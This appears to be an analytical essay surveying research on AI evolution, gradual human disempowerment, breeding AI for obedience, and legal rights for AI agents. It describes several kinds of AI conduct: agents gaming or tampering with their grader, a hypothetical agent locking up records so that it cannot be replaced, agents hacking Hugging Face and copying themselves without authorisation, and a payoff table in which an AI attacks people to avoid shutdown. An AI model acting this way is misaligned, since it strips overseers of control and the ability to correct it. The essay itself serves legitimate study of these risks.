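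Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, and estimate that each takes three months to a year. At that rate, 232 periods would last 58 to 232 years, and 48 periods would last 12 to 48 years. Hendrycks thinks that several generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes. If each took one minute, 232 would take less than four hours. But that could only be true of software, and Ely and Szentes's machines also have to build hardware.

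Better monitoring can also greatly slow the spread of these variants, an effect Theorem 3 leaves out. In the table above, the fastest-growing variants gain about 0.5% per period and would take about 930 periods to go from 1% to half of the population. If the measurements were ten times as precise, the fastest variants would gain only 0.005% per period and take about 92,000 periods, or about 23,000 years at three months per period. A milder penalty would let them spread faster, but a society that could measure this precisely would have little reason to worry about the theorem.

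A variant that reached half of the population would also be far from a catastrophe. In the illustrative economy, a machine that makes 1.02 copies still makes 0.98 units of goods, so people get 2% less from each such machine than before. Human consumption can reach zero only if further variants appear, each copying itself more than the last. Ely and Szentes prove which equilibria are stable, but they do not show how the economy would move from one to the other.

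### Copying errors, regulators and the electricity supply

The model assumes that machines decide how much of their output goes into building more machines. Ely and Szentes suggest robots that produce robots as a literal example, and AI that helps to train other AI as an existing one. An AI that helps to train its successor may well influence what the successor is like, but a company would have to go further to let it decide how much revenue goes into data centres.

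The model also assumes that an error passes unnoticed into every later copy. This is a strange assumption for installation errors, because anyone can compare two files without understanding what either does. A company could refuse to run software that does not match the approved version. Deliberate changes by developers are harder to deal with. A retrained AI system is supposed to differ from the old one, so comparing files will not reveal whether it also promotes itself slightly more.

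The model has no regulator, but one could act on differences in readings that buyers ignore. Buyers treat every reading in the normal range alike because they know that essentially all machines on the market are normal. Suppose a regulator instead scrapped copies at random, more often the higher the reading. Normal machines might lose 10% of their copies on average, and variants that make 1.01 copies might lose 11%. A normal machine would then keep 0.9 copies and a variant 1.01 × 0.89 = 0.899, so the variant would slowly die out even though the measurements were as noisy as before. The drawback is that a tenth of the good copies would be scrapped too. This suggests that noise alone does not ruin the efficient economy, and that much depends on how people respond to it.

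In Ely and Szentes's model, the measurement error is random, and machines cannot affect it. A regulator would face a harder problem if AI systems could interfere with the measurement. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment and human control erodes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands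 of years without making them better at escaping, but AI developers are breeding for intelligence, which may help a system deceive them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that human buyers, through their choices, breed AI to be docile. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can only test how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how close AI is to reproducing outside human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a deployment has become capable of evolving.

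In Ely and Szentes's model, people control the electricity supply and machines never seize it. Yet people go on providing the same amount even when they earn nothing from it and have nothing to consume, which I find the hardest assumption to accept. Each owner is too small to change the outcome, but a government could cut the supply, and hungry people would presumably want it to. The model also has no workers, so it does not cover jobs. Its machines compete with one another, unlike those in the economist Anton Korinek's model, where humans and machines share resources.

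### When selection favours helping people

Selection can also work in people's favour. In the model of Lo and Zhao, an AI system can either help people, at some cost to its own growth, or put everything into making more of itself. Now and then a failure hits all copies of a model at once, and people repair some of them. If they prefer to repair the helpful ones, helping works as insurance. Without any other reward, selection favours a population that helps in this share of cases (or never, if the result is negative):

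*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and *c* is what a system loses by helping. People support a helpful system with probability *s*, their accuracy, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The ratio *k* compares the AI's ability to repair itself with people's ability to repair it.

Suppose failures happen in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. If people never make mistakes and AI cannot repair itself, selection favours helping 20% of the time. If people are 90% accurate, this falls to about 8%. If the AI can also repair itself a tenth as well as people can, it falls to zero.

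Rewarding helpful systems even when nothing has gone wrong can do much more than repairs alone. If the extra reward makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours helping all the time. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of a system's normal growth would be enough.

Imperfect judgement is less damaging here than in Ely and Szentes's economy because the penalty is proportional. If a population helps slightly less often, it loses slightly more support. In Ely and Szentes's economy, a machine that copies itself slightly too much almost never gets caught. Much therefore depends on whether buyers and regulators can penalise small deviations.

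Lo and Zhao doubt that people will keep this up, because checking AI systems takes effort and people who don't do it still benefit from others' checks. Harsh penalties can also favour systems that only appear helpful. But in their model, AI that cannot repair itself can't drive the human population to zero, because fewer people means fewer repairs and therefore less AI. This protection no longer applies once AI can recover and grow without human help.

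## The case that people are displaced gradually without any AI seeking it

In Lo and Zhao's model, people are safe as long as AI needs them for repairs. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, makes a similar argument about human institutions. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, consent and attention. If AI can supply these things or make them unnecessary, institutions lose a reason to look after people. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked and none sought power.

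The argument holds even if institutions are not purely selfish. A hospital may treat its patients well because its nurses care about them. Those nurses can also strike or resign, and managers have to listen because the hospital can't run without them. A hospital that runs on AI could keep the same mission statement, but nobody on the wards could force the managers to follow it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that individual decisions to delegate are often rational for whoever makes them, but that people could eventually lose the ability to set goals for their societies and to achieve them.

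### The economy, culture and the state

Most people depend on work for their income and much of their bargaining power. As in Hendrycks's argument, competition pushes companies to replace people such as accountants with cheaper AI, and later to let AI decide what to produce and where to invest. Economists disagree about how far wages would fall, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to matter less and less, both as workers and as decision-makers.

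One safeguard against harmful ideas has been that they weaken the groups that adopt them. A movement that persuaded its members to stop eating would not last long, and societies whose customs left people too sick to work have tended to lose out to others. Once AI does the work, harmful ideas can spread without making a society poorer. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch. The researcher Tom Davidson criticises much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but he thinks its point about culture is a great one.

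Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax a year, 80 of which depend on people's work. AI then makes the country much richer, and revenue rises to 400 units, of which 380 come from taxes on AI profits and only 20 depend on people's work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that depends on people's work | 80 of 100 | 20 of 400 |
| Revenue lost if half of that work stops for a year | 40% | 2.5% |
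| Share of revenue needed for schools that cost 20 units | 20% | 5% |

The richer government can afford the schools much more easily, but it also has less to lose by closing them. Educated workers used to pay back part of the cost in taxes, and now they hardly do. The government might be generous for decades, but people would depend on its goodwill.

*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, compares this to countries that live on oil. It states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments spend a lot of oil money on their citizens but give them little say in how the country is run, and a state funded by AI would probably look more like that. The paper urges governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care about workers. But the tax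 would also make the state more dependent on AI for income, so it could pay for people's needs without restoring their bargaining power.

The table leaves out elections. A government that can lose office has a reason to please voters even if none of them works.

### How loss in one area weakens protection in the others

Elections protect people only if the loser leaves office. A president who ignored the result would risk civil servants stopping work and soldiers refusing orders. If AI did those jobs, that risk would shrink. People who had lost their wages would also have less money to fund political parties, unions and lawsuits. Yet they would need the state more, because only the state could tax AI companies on their behalf.

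Culture can weaken the other two protections. A co-author who replied to Davidson is most worried that people will come to believe it is good to hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible. Voters who believed this would not use whatever power they still had. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole process starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. But its evidence that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections is thin, and companies can replace accountants without anyone's values changing first.

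Davidson asks why the three areas would not protect one another instead, given that they start in reasonable shape. People who keep most of the money can pay for media they like and politicians who serve them. The co-author agrees that the economy and culture are closely linked, but thinks they could just as easily go wrong together. A lot therefore depends on the size of the first loss. If people lose only a little income, they can vote to get it back, but if they lose nearly all of it within a few years, the other protections may already be too weak.

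### Losing the power to bid

Andrew Critch and David Krueger described the economic part of this argument in 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They considered a world in which most people have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species" because AI has displaced them economically.

In their scenario, idealists first set up autonomous corporations, which are companies that run without people, to make finance or supply chains more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and sell raw materials to the first ones, until the whole economy can run without people.

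Critch and Krueger think the threat to human survival comes from the side effects of replacing workers, not from the replacement alone. A machine economy might use up resources that people need or produce waste they can't live with, and people would have nothing to offer in exchange for restraint. No single person or company would have decided to build this economy, so nobody would be in charge of making it safe. People might still be fine if the leading corporations agreed to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection, but the corporations would need a reason other than people's economic output.

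The scenario also depends on who owns the corporations. The corporations can cut people off entirely only if they keep their earnings or if their human owners no longer have any real say.

### What a survival drive would add

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back.

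People can lose influence to an AI that has no survival drive, as the shop's pricing program shows. A desire to survive would not make an AI cheaper or better at its job, so it does little to explain why people start handing over work and decisions.

A survival drive matters more when people want to reverse a decision. Suppose a company's AI agent handles refunds badly, and the company considers hiring people again. Switching back would cost $100,000 and save $120,000, so the company would go ahead. But an agent that wanted to avoid replacement could keep its records in a form that only it could easily use. If this added $50,000 to the cost of switching, the company would keep the agent. This wouldn't look like a takeover, and the company might never find out why switching was so expensive. If agents did this in thousands of companies, people would find it much harder to take back what they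 had handed over.

Displacement can also become hard to reverse even if no AI resists, because staff forget how to do the work and companies that profit from AI lobby against restrictions. Survival-driven agents would make this problem worse.

A single agent could also bring about a similar outcome on purpose, without wanting to survive for its own sake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with no competitors, whose goal is human welfare, could find it rational to leave people with formal authority but no effective power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition is enough to displace people without any agent planning it.

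### Would the people who control AI lose power too?

Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear and that states may then neglect most of their citizens. But he doubts that all humans would lose power if AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people in charge of it want. Suppose workers get 60% of a country's income and owners of capital get 40%. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the human owners get 100%. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

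On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality between people. Davidson points out that a few governments and AI companies would matter most, and that the dozens of people who run them would have truthful AI to warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

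Most people would lose their work and influence whether or not any AI sought to displace them, but the difference affects whether anyone could still change the outcome.

Kulveit replied to Davidson's post that formal power may come to give its holders little real control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. People who own shares in AI companies might end up in a similar position. Their property would also depend on the state choosing to protect it. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

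Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II was overthrown a few decades later. The closest parallel would be AI taking over some countries by force while others surrendered to avoid the same fate. The example shows that a ruler can lose power and keep the title, but it is poor evidence that this happens peacefully.

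Much of this disagreement is about whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution. Officials would then approve whatever it recommended, and no human would have much real power. He expects both the state and its citizens to fight the alternative, an AI that serves one person, such as the president, because it would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's formal duty to protect its people. Kulveit answers that leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. That is plausible for a prime minister with a large civil service, but less so for a founder who controls most of a company's votes.

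Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more pessimistic than Davidson. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users, provided nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

Davidson also tries to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models. To compete, people have to use AI that gives them a little of what they want and diverts more than 99% of the resources to its own ends. They then adopt beliefs that excuse this and avoid AI that would tell them the truth. He finds this story coherent but unlikely. It requires misaligned AI, but not AI that seeks power.

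### Could people with AI advisers prevent it?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If people have capable and honest AI advisers, they can ask whether they would lose control under a new arrangement. Shareholders could then vote against it, citizens could elect somebody else, and courts could deal with organisations that had departed from their purpose. Greenblatt expects self-interest to be enough for at least some humans to keep power.

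One reply is that caution puts people at too great a competitive disadvantage. A co-author imagines two teams of people and AI, where only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The first team asks its AI to gain it as much power as possible. The second asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The co-author expects the first team to survive but its humans to lose control.

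Greenblatt asks why only one team should survive. Suppose the first team's wealth grows by 10% a year and the second team's by 8%, because its humans take time to check things. After 30 years, the second team's share of the total has fallen from 50% to 37%, but it is ten times as rich as it was and its humans are still in control. They are in serious danger only if the other team can seize their property or ruin the environment they live in. So the two-team example works better for armies than for most companies.

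Even good advice may not solve problems that require nearly everyone to act. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI advisers negotiate a treaty to stop a race towards less oversight, but the other half thought the idea was stupid, the race would continue. One author thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

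Advisers may also tell people what they want to hear. The researcher Steve Byrnes half-jokingly proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that follows the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise. Someone who prefers not to question a cherished belief can end up badly off even with an obedient AI. An adviser that overrode such preferences might give better advice, but the person would not be fully in control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an AI that only gives advice erodes a person's power because it is optimising for something else.

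Another commenter responds that people who do listen to good advice would keep their influence. If they were only 1% of people, humanity might lose 99% of its control over the future, but the loss would happen only once. This argument works for wealth that people can hold separately. It works less well for a treaty or an election, where the 1% would be outvoted.

Another reply is that a gradual loss of power could be dangerous even if it is never complete. One co-author is interested in gradual loss partly because it raises the risk of a takeover, much as a race between AI developers does. An AI that already runs a country's payments and power grid has a better chance of seizing control than one that must first break into them. So even if Davidson is right that the elite would keep its power for a long time, everyone else's gradual loss of power could still endanger the elite too.

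### Would people put up with it?

One critic in the same discussion asks what would stop a politician from winning on the message that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues" for AI gods. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a similar objection from sociology, that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes things worse but omits feedback that slows the process, such as protests, strikes and new political movements. He also expects the process to differ between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

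Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. They show that people resist, but he concedes that the direct impact of resistance was often short-lived. He also mentions the American screenwriters who used collective bargaining and strikes to demand limits on AI. A strike works as long as the studio needs writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will therefore lose the power to resist as their reasons to do so grow.

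This is also a problem for Davidson's suggestion that much of the work can wait. He argues that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand it and powerful AI to help them fix it. That is a real advantage, provided that people act while they still can.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

If timing matters this much, it would help to know how far the process has gone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them with few changes and came back for the next one.

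Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on, but this may be because different people were giving feedback.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the worry about AI advisers, because a company that trains its AI on user approval may produce an adviser that users like but should not trust. A model that Anthropic had trained to select helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes selected the more disempowering answer.

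Sharma and colleagues measure something narrower than gradual disempowerment. By their definition, a woman who lost her job to AI would not count as disempowered if she understood why and acted on her own values, even if nobody in power had any reason to listen to her. They suggest that the two may be connected. If people working with AI outcompete people who work alone, but what they produce reflects their own values less well, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

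*AI-amplified democratic backsliding* tries to measure how exposed countries are to political loss. It combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 general indicators of democratic health, and it looks for small early signs because the damage may be hard to reverse. Three quarters of the indicators would apply even without AI, so a bad score may mostly reflect problems a country already had.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale for human influence over civilisation as a whole, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The scale is only a concept so far, and it does not show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a world in which everyone has some say or one in which a few hundred people make all the decisions, so the scale could not settle the disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit.

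## The case that AI agents will remain tools shaped by their buyers

A scale of human influence matters less if people are unlikely to lose much of it. Several prominent sceptics expect AI agents to keep doing what their buyers want, and Yang and Zhai expect the same of most agents. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that intelligence does not make a system want to survive. Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, argue that people select AI for obedience, much as they have bred dogs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that companies, courts and regulators slow the adoption of AI and keep people in control of it. The sceptics could be right even if one of these arguments fails, because an AI that did want to survive would still need people to buy it and put it in charge of something.

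### Intelligence without a survival instinct

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that animals want to survive because they evolved, and that AI can serve whatever goals people give it because it did not. They think intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, are both far more worried about AI than he is.

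This argument assumes that self-preservation has to come from evolution or from a designer. Chess programs seem to support that. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026) points out that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay the best humans but are no harder to control.

The usual reply is that an agent may protect itself because doing so helps with its task. Boudry answers that a real chess engine, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, doesn't resist being switched off, even just before its winning move. But a chess engine can only choose among legal moves, none of which protects its power supply, while an agent with a command line has more options.

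One participant in a discussion of Boudry's views at Human Progress gives the example of a missile, which has no wish to survive and follows a strategy that ends in blowing itself up. That seems right, but a missile that dodges interceptors is still hard to stop.

Boudry also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that each run briefly for one task. Such a product may have no lasting entity to preserve, which makes a unified survival instinct less likely. However, a product that keeps its memory and instructions between tasks could still work to preserve itself.

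Boudry proposes that every goal should hold only "until further notice", so that an authorised person can always overrule it. If developers could reliably train agents this way, the problem would mostly go away. But the condition has to cover more than obedience, because an agent that obeys every instruction to stop could still have a reason to avoid receiving one.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack. LeCun did not change his mind, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames badly designed sandboxes and calls such incidents preventable. Boudry adds that there is no evidence that the agents resisted shutdown, and that the attack ended when Hugging Face's security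 team intervened.

So the incident is poor evidence of a survival instinct, but LeCun's explanation isn't very reassuring. If agents broke into another company's systems because of a task people gave them, then ordinary goals can lead to serious harm without such an instinct, much as Omohundro predicted.

LeCun also told an audience in Seoul that October that an AI takeover is science fiction. He said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. The first reason may not last, because LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. His long-term case therefore depends on the goals people build into AI and how well they contain it.

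### Breeding for obedience

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) argues that AI meets this test. Developers decide which systems to build, release and abandon. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Developers can also select for the opposite of selfishness, as dog breeders did when they killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing.

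Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. His three conditions apply to dog breeding as well as to life in the wild, but selfishness is the expected result only in the wild. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have also bred dogs to fight. By their definition, an AI that an army selected for efficient killing would also be domesticated.

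The argument is reassuring only if the people who select AI want harmless systems and can recognise them. Boudry and Friederich think competition can help make them want such systems. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, costly settlements over security failures contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

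However, an airline's customers are at risk if the plane crashes, whereas an AI agent may harm people who did not buy it. For example, a company may be very satisfied with an agent that replaces one of its clerks. The comparison with dogs is therefore a better answer to the fear that AI will disobey than to the fear that it will displace people.

Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder is in charge of AI, since anyone can copy and modify open-weight models. Boudry replies that this was also true of dogs and medieval crops, which thousands of people bred for different purposes, and that such variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. But buyers with different purposes may still want some of the same traits. A hospital and a hobbyist would both probably prefer an agent that finishes its work despite obstacles, and that trait could also make the agent harder to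 stop.

Buyers can only select for what they observe, so they may miss the rare failures that worry Müller and colleagues. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. If customers then give it a billion tasks a year, it will happen about 1,000 times. The developer would probably notice by then and retrain the model, which is how Boudry says AI companies respond to apparent deception. This works only if no single failure is catastrophic.

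An intelligent AI might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide everything else. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument close to circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. Yet in his 2026 comments on the Hugging Face attack, Boudry accepts that AI might learn from its training data to imitate human self-preservation. He thinks the imitation could look exactly like genuine self-preservation, and he regards it as a real danger. He supports hard limits on agents that work alone for long periods without proper safeguards. If developers train away only the imitated behaviour they notice, some of the rest may remain.

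This brings Boudry closer to his critics on policy, but he still rejects the idea that sufficiently intelligent AI will inevitably protect itself. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that this idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

### What if some AI escapes its breeders?

Domesticated animals sometimes go feral, living and breeding without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral and competed for resources over many generations.

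Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are moving in this direction. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry answers that people still wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues respond that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but worry that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

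Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He also notes that feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI, whereas the several species of large animals that humans wiped out were no match for human intelligence.

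Using obedient AI to hunt feral systems is reasonable if the obedient AI is at least roughly as capable as they are. But it would need access to a great many computers and the authority to shut things down quickly, so people might hand it a lot of control to protect themselves from the feral systems.

### Adoption through companies, courts and regulators

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls normal technologies even though both transformed society. The essay describes current AI, predicts its course in the foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it.

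Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as one of a product. Some individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and people later adapt more fully to what the technology allows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in high-stakes fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulations change slowly. They also think a model's exam results are a poor guide to its economic impact. A model may pass a medical exam long before a hospital has worked out who checks its advice and who is liable when it is wrong.

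Electrification was slow for similar reasons. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came when they rearranged the factory around many small motors, which took decades.

AI adoption has sometimes been much faster. LeCun recalls in *Learning Abstractions* that nearly every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing that neural networks worked better. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well, because a misheard word rarely hurts anyone. His other example, automatic emergency braking, fits less well. Cars had braking systems based on neural networks within a few years, and Europe later made such systems mandatory. Regulation can therefore speed up adoption as well as slow it down. If AI became clearly safer than doctors at some task, a hospital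 might face lawsuits for not using it.

Competition could also put companies that are slow to hand over control to AI at a disadvantage. Borretti, in *The Education of a Doomer*, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people, companies and states that give more power to AI outcompete those that give it less. Whether they do depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose an insurer can pay a person $4 to check each decision its AI agent makes. Without the checks, one decision in 10,000 causes $50,000 of damage, an average of $5 per decision. If the insurer always has to pay for the damage, it saves money by keeping the checks. If only half of the victims notice and sue successfully, the insurer pays an average of $2.50 per decision without the checks, which is less than the $4 they cost, so a rival that keeps them is at a disadvantage.

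Narayanan and Kapoor also think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control, according to a summary by Aalborg University. This is their clearest disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues, who could accept that adoption will take decades. If AI eventually does the work of judges and officials too, slow adoption may only delay the loss of control.

Kapoor and Narayanan's work on agents in 2026 continues this argument. They co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The difference matters a great deal for jobs. For example, two agents might each handle 90% of refunds correctly. If one fails only on refunds in foreign currencies, a company can send those to a person and automate the rest. If the other fails unpredictably, a person has to check every refund.

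The paper came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show whether the attack changed Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. It identifies an obstacle that developers are trying to remove. If the developers succeed, Narayanan and Kapoor's case will depend more on law and liability.

### What would count as evidence against the sceptics

Boudry says that a genuinely Darwinian case would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deception passed on and helping them to spread. If this happened on the open market, it would be strong evidence against his view, but the evidence might come too late to be useful.

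An agent that resisted shutdown would be more ambiguous, because he could regard its resistance as an imitation of human behaviour. Rana and Singh want a test for evolving AI that covers the whole system around a model. Such a test could show whether people still control which agents reproduce, without requiring anyone to decide whether an agent's self-preservation was genuine.

LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that he would find it harder to dismiss an agent that escaped from a well-designed sandbox to keep itself running when this did nothing for its task. Such an agent would not be doing exactly what people asked.

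Narayanan and Kapoor think one new model should not settle much either way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls it strange that some readers had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same reasoning, one impressive model or one rogue agent would not refute them. Adoption would be more relevant evidence. It would count against them if hospitals, banks and courts handed over important decisions within a few years and those that kept human checks lost out to those that didn't. It would support them if a bank dropped its checks and had to restore them after losing a lawsuit.

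## The case for giving AI agents property and legal standing

AI agents cannot legally own property or be sued. Some scholars want to change this, arguing that an agent with its own interests is less dangerous if it can pursue them lawfully, because it then gains from trading with people and loses by fighting them. Lawsuits could also change how an agent behaves, as they can with a bank, because the agent would have money to lose.

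*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AI agents about as capable as people should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. The argument depends only on whether AI responds to incentives, not on whether it can suffer.

### When striking first pays

A company may delete or retrain its AI whenever it likes. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has a good reason to, because it pays for every hour the AI spends on its own goals. The AI has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disempower people in general, since the police and the government would take the company's side.

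Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". People attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI. The AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. In the table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is people's. Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
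|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help much, because it already expects people to delete it.

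The table gives a surprise attack a higher payoff than peace. That assumption is plausible for a company that can delete a program with one command, but less so for an AI whose attack would probably fail. Salib and Goldstein restrict the argument to AI of moderate power, because weaker systems can't threaten people and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

### Why a right not to be shut down may not be enough

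A more obvious solution is to forbid companies from deleting their AI while still letting them decide what it works on. With the numbers above, this could prevent conflict. Suppose the law transfers 1,500 units from people to an AI that obeys them. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

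But this result is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 2,999, so they would no longer gain by making it work for them.

The AI might also doubt that people would keep their promise. People give something up with each such right, and if the AI is getting stronger, they have a reason to break the promise while they still can.

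### How trade changes the payoffs

Courts could enforce small bargains between people and AIs, but not a peace treaty, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it. In a small bargain, a laboratory might give an AI some compute to use as it likes in return for a vaccine design. Today, the laboratory could take the design and withhold the compute, or the AI's owner could confiscate it.

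In the model, each enforceable trade is worth 3 units to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

In terms of the earlier comparison between *p* and *q*, trade raises what an agent can achieve by complying.

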